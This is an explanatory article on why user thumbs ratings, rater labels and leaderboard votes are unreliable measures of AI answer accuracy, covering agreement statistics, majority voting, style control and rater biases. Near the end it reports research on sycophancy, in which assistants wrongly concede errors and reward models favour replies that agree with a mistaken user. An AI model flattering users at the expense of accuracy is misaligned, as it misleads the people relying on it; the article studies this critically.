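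The share of thumbs up was above average in conversations where users had come to believe something false, but well below average where they had acted against their own values or taken on judgements that weren't theirs. In a separate sample of conversations, most users who had acted on such false beliefs still held them.

Part of this contrast follows from the definitions. The researchers often recognised a harmful action by the user's regret, and a user who expresses regret is unlikely to click thumbs-up. The result for false beliefs doesn't have this problem, and it matters more for accuracy. A user who has been persuaded of something untrue has no reason to mark the answer down. The same is true of the 80 wrong answers with a thumbs-up in the invented example, except that here the users had sometimes made major changes to their lives because of the error.

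The study's ratings applied to whole conversations, so a thumbs-up might have rewarded a useful reply elsewhere in the exchange. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. A conversation can also count as risky when the assistant made no false statement itself but failed to challenge one.

The mix of conversations that users rate can also change over time. In the same data, the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe risk rose over the year. Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause, but one possibility they raise is that better models gave users fewer basic failures to complain about. If so, other kinds of conversation would make up a larger share of the ratings even if they were no more common in the product. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones, which made them the only practical source for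 a year-long comparison.

### Feedback in the user's own words

Many people who never click thumbs-up or thumbs-down still react to an answer in their next message. A user might reply to the long answer about Bush with "Two terms from 2001 would end in 2009," which identifies the error, while a thumbs-down would not.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, searched for such reactions in two public collections. WildChat contains conversations from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena. They labelled 109 conversations by hand, marking each later message as praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, saying the answer was wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something missing.

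Negative feedback was common and praise was rare. In the WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 users gave some kind of feedback in their second message. In the LMSYS sample, 43 of 74 did, but that figure is probably inflated because the conversations came from an earlier collection of examples of feedback. All 34 WildChat conversations had at least two messages from the user, so that sample excludes everyone who left after one answer, whether satisfied or fed up.

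A message also counts as "negative" if it asks for an addition, such as a label on a chart's vertical axis, even though the chart may be accurate. A count of negative messages therefore measures how often users wanted something more or different, and only some of those cases involve a false claim.

To study more conversations than they could read, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini find the feedback. Compared with the hand labels for whole conversations, 61 percent of the messages it identified as feedback were correct, and it found only 36 percent of the actual feedback. These errors affect their larger comparisons, in which requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than other requests in both collections. In examples they read, users praised the model for not refusing an improper request. Many of the prompts followed by praise in LMSYS were attempts at jailbreaking, or getting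 a model to break its safety rules, and the users praised the model to encourage it to go further.

In WildChat, by contrast, the prompts whose answers users praised were the best written on average. The researchers suggest that these users were rewarding good answers to specific, difficult requests. The same thanks may therefore indicate a good answer on one site and a successful jailbreak on another. A thumbs-up alone is ambiguous in the same way and comes with even less text to resolve the ambiguity.

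Liu and colleagues then tested whether the feedback could improve a model. Simply training two small models towards answers users praised and away from those they criticised gave mixed results. On LMSYS data, one model's score on MT-Bench, a test with 80 short question sets, stayed at 6.09. Its score on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, fell from 26.0 to 21.3.

They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers that users had criticised, either from scratch or using the criticism, and trained the small models on the rewrites. Including the criticism raised the MT-Bench score in three of four comparisons but lowered the WildBench score in all four. One explanation they offer for the lower WildBench scores is that the requests in that benchmark are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess what users left unsaid follows them less closely.

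Those scores came from a language model acting as judge. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that such judges often miss the improvements that users' comments produce. The researchers asked directly whether a revised answer dealt with the user's complaint. On real conversations, a strong model's revisions did so 89 percent of the time when the model could read the complaint and 70 percent when it couldn't. For a smaller model, the figures were 53 and 26 percent.

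A model that has read the complaint has an advantage on this test, and the verdicts on real conversations agreed only weakly with a human check. Still, the size of the gap suggests that users often point out faults a model wouldn't find on its own. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used a model to sort the comments and estimate that about 48 percent of the criticism would apply to anyone asking the same question. The rest is more like a user getting a pasta recipe and then saying the dish should be vegan, which is useful to that user but doesn't show whether the recipe was sound.

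### The case for thumbs

Despite these faults, hired raters can't fully replace thumbs ratings, because the ratings come from people doing real tasks. A user who pastes a formula into a spreadsheet and gets an error message knows the formula didn't work, which a contractor couldn't have learned from a rubric. Thumbs ratings also arrive continuously, in every language and subject that people use, including those where a company hasn't thought to hire experts.

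Thumbs ratings are also somewhat related to what people do later. Han and colleagues followed new users of Meta's chatbot and found that a share of thumbs up 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 5 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. A similar difference in thumbs down was associated with 7 percent lower odds. People may return to a chatbot that is pleasant to use but misinforms them, so this supports thumbs only as a measure of satisfaction.

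A company can learn more about accuracy from a thumbs-down than from a thumbs-up. In the invented example, every thumbs-down marks a real error, but only because users have no other reason to click it. Suppose, more realistically, that users also give a thumbs-down to 0.1 percent of the other 98,000 answers because they dislike the tone or length. That adds 98 thumbs-down, 8 of them on wrong answers. Of the 138 answers with a thumbs-down, 48 are now wrong, or 35 percent, compared with 10 percent of all answers. Among answers with a thumbs-up, 8 percent are wrong, which is only slightly below the overall rate.

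Thumbs-down ratings are therefore a good place to start looking for errors. Liu and colleagues' findings on written feedback give some support to the idea that complaints usually concern real faults, since refusals made up less than 3 percent of the responses they sampled and were no more common before criticism than before praise. But those 48 wrong answers are a tiny part of the 10,000 in the example, and they tend to be errors that users can see for themselves, such as code that won't run.

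Thumbs ratings are also more useful for comparing two versions of a model than for measuring one. If a company assigns users to the versions at random, both groups should have the same mix of people who tend to complain and people who tend to praise, and habits such as clicking at the end of a conversation should affect both scores alike. The difference between the scores can therefore be meaningful even if neither score is meaningful on its own.

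This works only if users spot errors equally well in both versions. Suppose that the new version in the invented example is wrong 15 percent of the time instead of 10, but writes so convincingly that users notice only a tenth of its errors. They notice 1,500 errors and give 30 thumbs down, while the other 98,500 answers get 985 thumbs up. The score rises from 96 to 97 even though accuracy has fallen from 90 to 85 percent. To discover the drop, the company would have to pay someone to fact-check a random sample of all answers, whether or not anyone had clicked on them.

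## When raters disagree: error, ambiguity and real differences of opinion

Suppose the company does pay for fact-checking and has two people check each answer. On some answers, one will write "correct" and the other "incorrect". If this happens often, the label depends heavily on who checked the answer, and one person's mark is a poor standard for judging anything else. Researchers therefore report inter-rater agreement, which measures how often raters give the same label. Different formulas can produce very different figures from the same marks.

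### Three measures of the same marks

In this invented example, two raters each mark the same 100 answers.

| | B: correct | B: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| A: incorrect | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the marks match, here (80 + 5)/100 = 0.85.

Raters would sometimes agree by chance, so Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected if each rater assigned marks at random but at their usual rate. Rater A marks 88 percent of answers correct and rater B 87 percent, so by chance they would both mark an answer correct 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.766 of the time and incorrect 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.016 of the time, for a total of about 0.781.

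kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) ≈ 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. The statistician Kilem Gwet assumed that raters guess only on hard items, and that hard items are scarce when nearly all the labels are the same. The average share marked correct, *p*, is 0.875 here. Gwet estimated the share of guesses as 4*p*(1 − *p*), or 0.4375, and assumed that guesses match half the time, so chance agreement is only 0.219. AC1 is therefore (0.85 − 0.219)/(1 − 0.219), or about 0.81.

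On a scale that many papers use to describe kappa, 0.31 is "fair" and 0.81 is "almost perfect". The two values differ so much because the labels are lopsided. If the raters had agreed on 43 correct and 42 incorrect answers and split the other 15 as before, raw agreement would still be 0.85, but kappa and AC1 would both be about 0.70.

Two raters can agree on most items and still have a kappa of zero. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), which uses Japanese school tests, two people marking one model's maths answers had 70 percent raw agreement and a kappa of 0.00. The paper attributes this to imbalanced labels. Kappa is always zero if one rater gives every item the same mark, however often the other rater's marks match.

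All three figures are correct, but the full table is more useful than any of them. Between them, the raters marked 20 of the 100 answers incorrect, but they agreed on only 5 of those. That is a concern for anyone relying on the raters to find errors, and it isn't visible from an AC1 of 0.81. A reader given only one coefficient needs to know at least which one it is, how common each label was, and how ties were handled.

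### Published agreement rates

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) shows how much ties affect measured agreement between raters. People agreed with each other on 81 percent of comparisons with ties excluded and 63 percent with ties included. Part of the drop comes from adding a third option, since two people choosing at random would agree half the time with two options and a third of the time with three.

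OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on work from 44 occupations, such as legal documents and engineering designs. Professionals from the relevant occupation compared the results without knowing who or what had produced them. The paper scores a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defines two graders' agreement as 1 minus the gap between their scores. A win and a tie therefore count as half agreement, and two people picking at random among the three verdicts would average 56 percent agreement. The researchers considered kappa less applicable to ordered scores like these, although weighted kappa is designed for them. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used weighted kappa on MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each.

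In other tests, raters judge whether an answer meets a specific criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed 60,896 grades from physicians on OpenAI's health test. *BLUEX v2* (2026) covers open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. *MKA* (2026) covers professional tasks and uses pass-or-fail criteria and GDPval's formula for agreement.

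| Source | What raters judged | Measure | Two people | LLM judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's screened contractors | Which answer is better | Raw agreement | 72.6% | Not applicable |
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | Which answer is better | Raw agreement without ties | 81% | 85% |
| Zhang and colleagues, on MultiPref | Which answer is better | Weighted kappa | 0.27 | Not applicable |
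| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which piece of work is better | 1 minus gap in scores | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| Borgohain and Mariathas, on HealthBench | Whether an answer meets a criterion | Range of agreement rates | 55–75% | 55–75% |
| *BLUEX v2* | Whether an exam answer meets a criterion | Raw agreement; kappa | 94.5%; 0.82 | 87–89.5%; 0.64–0.69 |
| *MKA* | Whether work meets a criterion | 1 minus gap in scores | 99.8% | 96.2% |

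The professionals in GDPval spent over an hour on each comparison but agreed only 70.8 percent of the time. More time and expertise don't guarantee agreement on which work is better overall, because the graders also weighed style, format and relevance. Agreement on the pass-or-fail criteria in *MKA*, measured with the same formula, was almost perfect. The tasks differed too, but narrow questions leave less room for personal taste.

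Criteria alone don't stop raters from disagreeing, as HealthBench shows. The range in the table comes from HealthBench's original evaluation. Borgohain and Mariathas counted each pairing of an answer with a criterion once, and found that physicians split on 22.5 percent of these pairings. A criterion such as "asks for the missing information a doctor would need" still calls for judgement.

Agreement between raters also depends on which answers they compare. On GDPval, it was highest for weak models, whose work graders could easily tell from a professional's. A developer who tests raters on easy pairs will get a high agreement rate that may not hold when they compare two strong models.

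### How high an LLM judge can score

Researchers often treat the rate at which people agree with each other as an upper limit on how well an automated judge can match human labels. *Can LLMs Grade Short-Answer Reading Comprehension Questions* (2023) describes this intuition, but reports that GPT-4 matched the reference labels more often than expert raters matched each other on one version of its task. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people 85 percent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81 percent of the time.

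A judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, because its errors need not add to theirs. Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, and raters work independently and judge 80 percent of answers correctly. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.64 + 0.04 = 68 percent of the time. A perfect judge agrees with a rater whenever the rater is right, which is 80 percent of the time. That is 12 points higher than the agreement between raters, but the judge still appears to be wrong on a fifth of the answers.

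HealthBench makes it possible to estimate such a limit from real data. It uses macro F1, which *ClinConsensus* (2026) recommends when one label is much more common than the other. The F1 for each label is twice the number of matches on that label, divided by the sum of twice the matches and the number of disagreements. In the invented table, that is 160/175, or 0.91, for "correct" and 10/25, or 0.40, for "incorrect". Macro F1 is the average of the two, 0.66, so the rare label counts as much as the common one.

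GPT-4.1 scores 0.709 against the physicians, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) got 0.707 when it repeated the test on a sample of the same data. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute this score mainly to the physicians' disagreement, which limits how well any grader can score. Their totals allow a rough check if we assume that every case had exactly two graders, as 94.1 percent did. Two physicians scored against each other would then get about 0.68, and a judge that matched every unanimous pair would get between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on how it marked the split cases. GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does, but the physicians' disagreement doesn't explain why it scores below 0.80.

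Developers can raise the limit by settling disagreements before they test the judge. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians had an F1 of 0.756 against each other but 0.858 and 0.898 against the adjudicated labels. The last two figures are probably too high, since each physician's own marks would have helped determine the labels. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) avoids this by comparing each of three physicians with the other two and having a fourth decide where those two disagree.

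An LLM judge's measured agreement with humans also depends on whom the developer hires as raters. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares crowd workers with screened experts using MultiPref, which has labels from two of each for every pair of answers. On the 2,885 pairs where both crowd workers agreed with each other and both experts did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time. All three LLM judges agreed more often with the crowd workers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A developer could therefore report higher agreement with humans by using crowd workers instead of experts, without changing the judge. The data don't include whether the answers were true, so they can't show which group was the better standard.

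The experts and crowd workers ranked the six models in the same order because their differences over individual answers mostly cancelled out. Jha calculates a 0.86 probability that switching groups would change the order of ten models. Such differences affect tests of an LLM judge more than rankings of models, since researchers usually score a judge answer by answer.

Matching people on average is even weaker evidence. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of reasoning in German law, a judge's average score was only 0.01 points below the reviewers'. The paper therefore also applied a stricter test of whether a judge could replace a person. With one expert's grades as the standard, GPT-5.4-mini passed on solutions written by people but failed on those written by language models. That failure matters more for anyone planning to grade models with such a judge.

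### Why raters disagree

The evidence against carelessness as a cause of disagreement between raters is mixed. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked raters' mouse movements to see which words they read, and found no link between reading less of an answer and disagreeing more. On HealthBench, differences in how lenient physicians were accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in grades. Removing the grades of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

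A careful person can still be inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same biopsies twice. For one borderline diagnosis, they agreed with their own earlier reading only 53 percent of the time. No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so some of the disagreement there may come from this kind of inconsistency.

When instructions are vague, raters invent their own standards. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), people who independently wrote grading criteria for the same questions produced 10.7 criteria on average, and two people's lists typically differed by 3.6. When people graded answers, only 46.7 percent of their pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other. In *BenGER*, raters agreed most where the criteria were structured and least on presentation and form.

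Raters sometimes disagree because the user's question is unclear. If someone asks how much of a medicine to take without giving their age, one physician may accept a standard adult dose while another wants the model to ask first. A separate panel of physicians had labelled some HealthBench questions for missing context or ambiguous wording. Graders disagreed on 28.0 percent of those cases, compared with 13.4 percent where the only uncertainty was medical and 13.2 percent where there was no uncertainty. Physicians seem able to agree on how an answer should handle an open medical question, provided they know what the user was asking. But these labels explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, so rewriting the questions would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

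Raters often differ in taste and values when they choose the better answer. Zhang and colleagues found opposing preferences in 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent of those in HelpSteer2, another dataset with three to five raters per pair. They excluded pairs where every rater had chosen a tie or had only a slight preference. Three of the researchers then looked for causes of the disagreement in 50 pairs from each dataset, allowing more than one cause per pair.

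| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors or invented claims in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Whether to refuse on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

These are rough estimates, and the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa just under 0.6. Still, most of the listed causes would remain even if every rater checked every fact. Zhang and colleagues also note that raters may miss an error or disagree about how much it matters, so even the fifth row includes more than failures to find the truth.

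Disagreements over safety may reflect raters' backgrounds. Researchers can study this with the DICES data set, in which many people from different groups judged each chatbot conversation. PRISM also recruited people from many countries, but Jha points out that it has only one participant per conversation. PRISM can show that people from different places ask for or prefer different things, but not whether two of them would disagree about the same answer.

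Finally, raters may know different things. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, two of the researchers graded answers using an official answer and the relevant documents. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.88, and the paper says the grading was feasible without specialist legal expertise. Without such reference material, facts are harder to judge than more visible faults. Hosking and colleagues reported agreement (AC1) of 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals.

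A split label looks the same whether it came from error, ambiguity or a real difference of opinion. *ToxiREX* (2026), which presents a data set about toxic comments, re-examined its English examples to find the source of each disagreement. It sorted the disagreements into mistakes, cases where both labels were right, cases where one disagreement had caused another, and cases that couldn't be resolved. This takes extra work, but an organiser can use the results to decide whether to retrain the raters, rewrite the instructions or accept that people differ.

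### Majority vote and its limits

If three independent raters are each right 80 percent of the time, all three are right in 51.2 percent of cases and exactly two are right in 38.4 percent, so a majority vote is right 89.6 percent of the time.

Now suppose that the raters are still right 80 percent of the time, but all make the same mistakes because they all miss the same fluently written errors. The majority is then right only 80 percent of the time. These raters agree on every answer and have a kappa of 1, while two of the independent raters agree only 68 percent of the time. The raters who share mistakes therefore score higher on any measure of agreement, even though their final labels are less accurate.

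*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, describes systematic differences between groups in how they read the same text. A vote can't settle differences like these either, because it returns the view of whichever group has more raters.

Voting also can't settle a disagreement between two raters, and most HealthBench cases have only two graders. The two experts on a MultiPref pair disagreed 50.1 percent of the time. When Jha tried different rules for breaking these ties, the share of pairs on which experts and crowd workers chose opposite winners ranged from 2.5 to 29.8 percent. Keeping only unanimous labels avoids ties, and Nie and colleagues found that it let them detect improvements in their reward models that they missed with single labels. But on MultiPref, requiring both groups to be unanimous would discard almost three quarters of the pairs.

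### Giving more weight to better raters

A vote counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each rater is, even when nobody knows the right labels. For marks of "correct" and "incorrect", it works as follows:

1. Use the vote on each answer as a first guess at whether the answer is right.
2. Treating those guesses as true, estimate how often each rater catches a wrong answer and how often each wrongly rejects a right one. Estimate the overall share of wrong answers too.
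3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is wrong.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates that 20 percent of answers are wrong. Rater A catches 90 percent of the wrong ones, B and C catch 30 percent each, and all three wrongly reject 5 percent of right answers. A then marks an answer incorrect, while B and C mark it correct. If the answer is wrong, the probability of those marks is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.441. If it is right, the probability is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045. Taking account of how common wrong answers are gives:

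P(wrong) = (0.2 × 0.441) / (0.2 × 0.441 + 0.8 × 0.045) ≈ 0.71

The majority accepted the answer, but the method concludes that it is probably wrong because A misses so little.

The calculation assumes that the raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose that of 100 answers, 70 are right, 10 contain obvious errors that everyone catches, and 20 contain plausible errors that only A catches. The vote accepts those 20. In step 2, B and C then appear perfect, while A seems to have wrongly rejected 20 of 90 good answers. Step 3 confirms the vote, so the method ends up treating A, the most accurate rater, as the least accurate.

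Reference labels can prevent this. Looking up the facts for even a few of the 20 answers would show that A's marks are right and B's and C's are wrong. The organiser can then set the raters' error rates using the checked answers instead of the vote. This adds back some of the expense the method was meant to avoid, but far less than checking every answer would.

### One label or the full spread

Some researchers prefer not to reduce the ratings to one label. A label of "A is better" may come from a vote of ten to nothing or six to four, and a model trained on the label alone cannot learn the difference. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models predicted about as strong a preference on divisive pairs as on pairs where raters agreed. A model trained with these rewards then gets a similar reward for an answer that only some raters prefer as for one that they all prefer. The researchers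 built a reward model that predicts a range of ratings for each answer instead of one score. It scored 0.16 higher at telling divisive pairs from agreed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Keeping the spread of ratings also makes tests fairer. If two of five physicians accept an answer, a model that accepts it has sided with a minority rather than made a mistake nobody else would make. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that a single "correct" label makes these two cases look identical.

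The objection to keeping the spread of ratings is that a factual question has one right answer, however people vote. If seven out of ten raters accept January 20, 2008 as George W. Bush's last day in office, those seven are wrong, because he left in 2009. A model trained to reproduce the 70 percent would learn how often people make that mistake, not how likely the date is to be correct. The case for keeping the spread is therefore strongest for questions of taste and values, where there may be no single right label.

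Many answers raise questions of both fact and opinion. Raters can reasonably disagree about whether a wrong year spoils an otherwise helpful answer, but not about the year itself. An organiser can separate the two by asking for a correctness rating on each claim and a preference rating on the whole answer, then keeping the spread of ratings only for preference. When raters disagree about a claim, the organiser has reason to look up the fact and replace their votes with the result. Claims they agree on need some checking too, because they may all have made the same mistake.

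## What raises a rating without making the answer more accurate

A rater who doesn't check a claim has to judge it by something else, such as whether the answer is confidently worded, looks thorough or confirms what the rater already believed. Several raters can accept the same false claim for these reasons, so the premise that raters can tell true from false doesn't always hold.

A feature of an answer biases its rating as a measure of accuracy if changing the feature changes the rating but not the answer's accuracy. For example, deleting "I think" and "but check the exact day" from the short answer about George W. Bush leaves its claims as true as before. If more raters then mark it correct, the hedging had been biasing their correctness ratings. If only its preference rating rises, raters may just like directness, which is reasonable, but it would be a mistake to treat that preference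 as evidence of accuracy.

### Experiments and regressions

The most direct way to show a bias is to prepare two versions of an answer that differ in one feature, assign raters to them at random and compare the ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They told some participants that a reply to a personal dilemma came from another person and told others that it came from an AI system. The replies were identical, but participants rated the supposedly human ones 0.64 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale.

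Most features are harder to change on their own. Making an answer sound more confident, for example, usually means rewriting it, which may add or drop claims, so someone has to check the accuracy of both versions. An experiment also doesn't show how often real answers differ as much as the two versions did.

A regression uses existing ratings. The researcher records features of each answer, such as its length and number of headings, and a program finds the weights that best predict the ratings. The weight on length estimates how much higher a longer answer is rated when the other recorded features are equal. This method works on many real questions, but it adjusts only for the recorded features. If longer answers tend to be more complete and the researcher didn't record completeness, the weight on length will include the value of being complete.

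### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues used both methods. Their ten error types were repetition, refusals, factual errors, harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, acting outside a chatbot's scope (such as offering to make a phone call), ignoring formatting instructions, irrelevance, misrepresenting information in the request, and self-contradiction. Crowd workers looked for these errors in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A separate group gave the overall scores without seeing the list, so the search for errors couldn't influence them.

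The researchers then predicted the overall scores from the error marks, using a form of regression that sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. Each weight is the expected drop in the score when that error is present. Refusals had the largest weight, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller ones. Four error types had a weight of zero, but they were the rarest, so the result doesn't mean that raters tolerate harmful content.

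Noise may explain part of the difference between refusals and factual errors. Raters agreed much less about factual errors than about refusals, and noise in a predictor tends to pull its regression weight towards zero. Raters may therefore object more strongly to the false claims they notice than the regression suggests. Even so, a low overall score in this data was a much better sign of a refusal than of a false claim.

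In the second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or to be authoritative and persuasive. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. Crowd workers again marked errors, and the researchers labelled 300 of the examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

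| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found factual errors in the confident answers about twice as often as in the cautious ones, but the crowd workers marked errors in the confident answers less than a third as often. Anyone relying on the crowd workers would have chosen the less accurate answers. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. The instructions therefore changed accuracy as well as tone, and nobody could have separated the two effects without the researchers' labels.

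The crowd workers were told to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence per pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was just over £13 an hour, which suggests they spent a little under three minutes checking each pair for all the error types. They probably missed some errors because they rushed. Rushing alone wouldn't explain why they missed more errors in confident answers, unless those answers took longer to check.

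Another group rated how assertive each answer was, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of overall quality, which means the two shared a little under half of their variation. It is unclear which influenced the other, because the form asked how "assertive and persuasive" the response was, and a good answer may persuade people because it is good.

The study's models date from 2023, and their errors may have been easier to spot than those of current models. The researchers also acted as the experts themselves, knowing what they hoped to find, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. If they spread the 300 examples evenly over the five instructions, each percentage in the last column is based on at most 60 answers, which would mean about 15 errors in the confident group and 7 or 8 in the cautious one. The finding that crowd workers missed most factual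 errors is therefore more certain than the exact size of confidence's effect.

### Length and formatting

Hosking and colleagues also found that overall scores rose with length until answers began to repeat themselves. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji tested raters on deliberately flawed answers. The raters favoured answers with factual errors over answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Giving separate scores for accuracy and other qualities improved the judgements of language models but made no significant difference to those of crowd workers, who can't mark an answer down for an error they haven't noticed.

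People still prefer longer answers from newer models. For Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users of a chat application compared two answers during their own conversations. An answer that was 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) shorter than the other won 20 percent of the time, while one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67 percent. Users also preferred richer formatting and answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users associate the wait with deeper thought.

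Chatbot Arena tries to remove such effects with "style control", described in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024). Style control adds four features to the Bradley-Terry calculation that turns votes into scores: the length of the answers and their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The difference in length is divided by the two answers' combined length, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

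In this invented example, raters compare models A and B in 1,000 votes. In 800 of them, A writes 600 tokens and B writes 200, so the length difference is (600 − 200)/(600 + 200) = 0.5. In the other 200, the answers are equally long, so the difference is zero.

| A's answer | Votes | Wins for A | Log odds of a win for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as long as B's | 800 | 560 (70%) | 0.85 |
| As long as B's | 200 | 90 (45%) | −0.20 |
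| All votes | 1,000 | 650 (65%) | 0.62 |

Without any adjustment, A leads by 0.62, or about 108 points on the chess scale. Controlling for length adds a term to the formula:

log odds that A wins = (a − b) + g × (length difference)

Here *g* is the effect of length, and *a* and *b* are the models' scores as before. When the lengths are equal, the last term is zero, so *a* − *b* is −0.20. For the longer answers, −0.20 + 0.5*g* = 0.85, so *g* is 2.1. After adjustment for length, A trails B by about 35 points.

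This adjustment estimates how A would do if its answers were as long as B's, but it doesn't show why voters liked the longer ones. A may have padded them, or it may have written more when the question was hard and used the space for a derivation or a warning the user needed. In the second case, the adjustment takes away credit that A had earned. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

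On the real leaderboard, style control moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. With style control, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts. Length had the largest effect of the four style features.

Scale AI's rankings also changed. Controlling for length lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth place. Controlling for formatting raised OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth, because o3 often returned text without the markup that the application displays as headings and lists. That correction seems fair, since the missing markup didn't make o3's claims less true. Controlling for loading time is harder to defend. It dropped Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second to seventh, but some of the extra time had probably gone into improving the answers, since Claude's thinking versions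 did better than the ordinary ones on difficult prompts.

Tone also affects votes. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues (2025) had a language model label the tone of answers on the leaderboard. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 percent of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. When Arena controlled for tone and emojis along with style, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell. Meta had customised the Llama version to appeal to human preferences, according to a statement from the leaderboard's operators quoted in Willison (2025).

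None of these adjustments involves fact-checking. They estimate how much of a model's lead is associated with its style, but the remaining lead may still depend on errors that voters missed. The same applies to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which predicts what an LLM judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. This adjustment raised the rank correlation between the judge's results and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, but Chatbot Arena's results come from voters whose preferences also depend on length.

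### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The claim that ratings encourage it most often rests on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found sycophancy in all five assistants it tested. For example, when a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions. Developers had used human feedback to train all five assistants, so the researchers looked for a cause in the ratings.

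"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. A regression on these features predicted which answer raters preferred in 71.3 percent of the pairs set aside for testing. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted a win, and truthfulness, as GPT-4 judged it, also helped. No feature changed an answer's chances of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters therefore favored both truth and agreement with the user, which conflict when the user is wrong.

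To study that case, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions. For each, they wrote a message from a user who believed it, and generated one reply that convincingly agreed and another that corrected the user and explained why. Five crowd workers chose between the replies without internet access. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. Because the workers were judging replies to someone else, the experiment tested whether they could resist a persuasive case for a falsehood, not whether they enjoyed being told they were right.

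The reward model used to train Claude 2 had learned partly from human ratings. When a correction was a bare statement that the user was wrong, the reward model scored a sycophantic reply higher 95 percent of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45 percent of the time.

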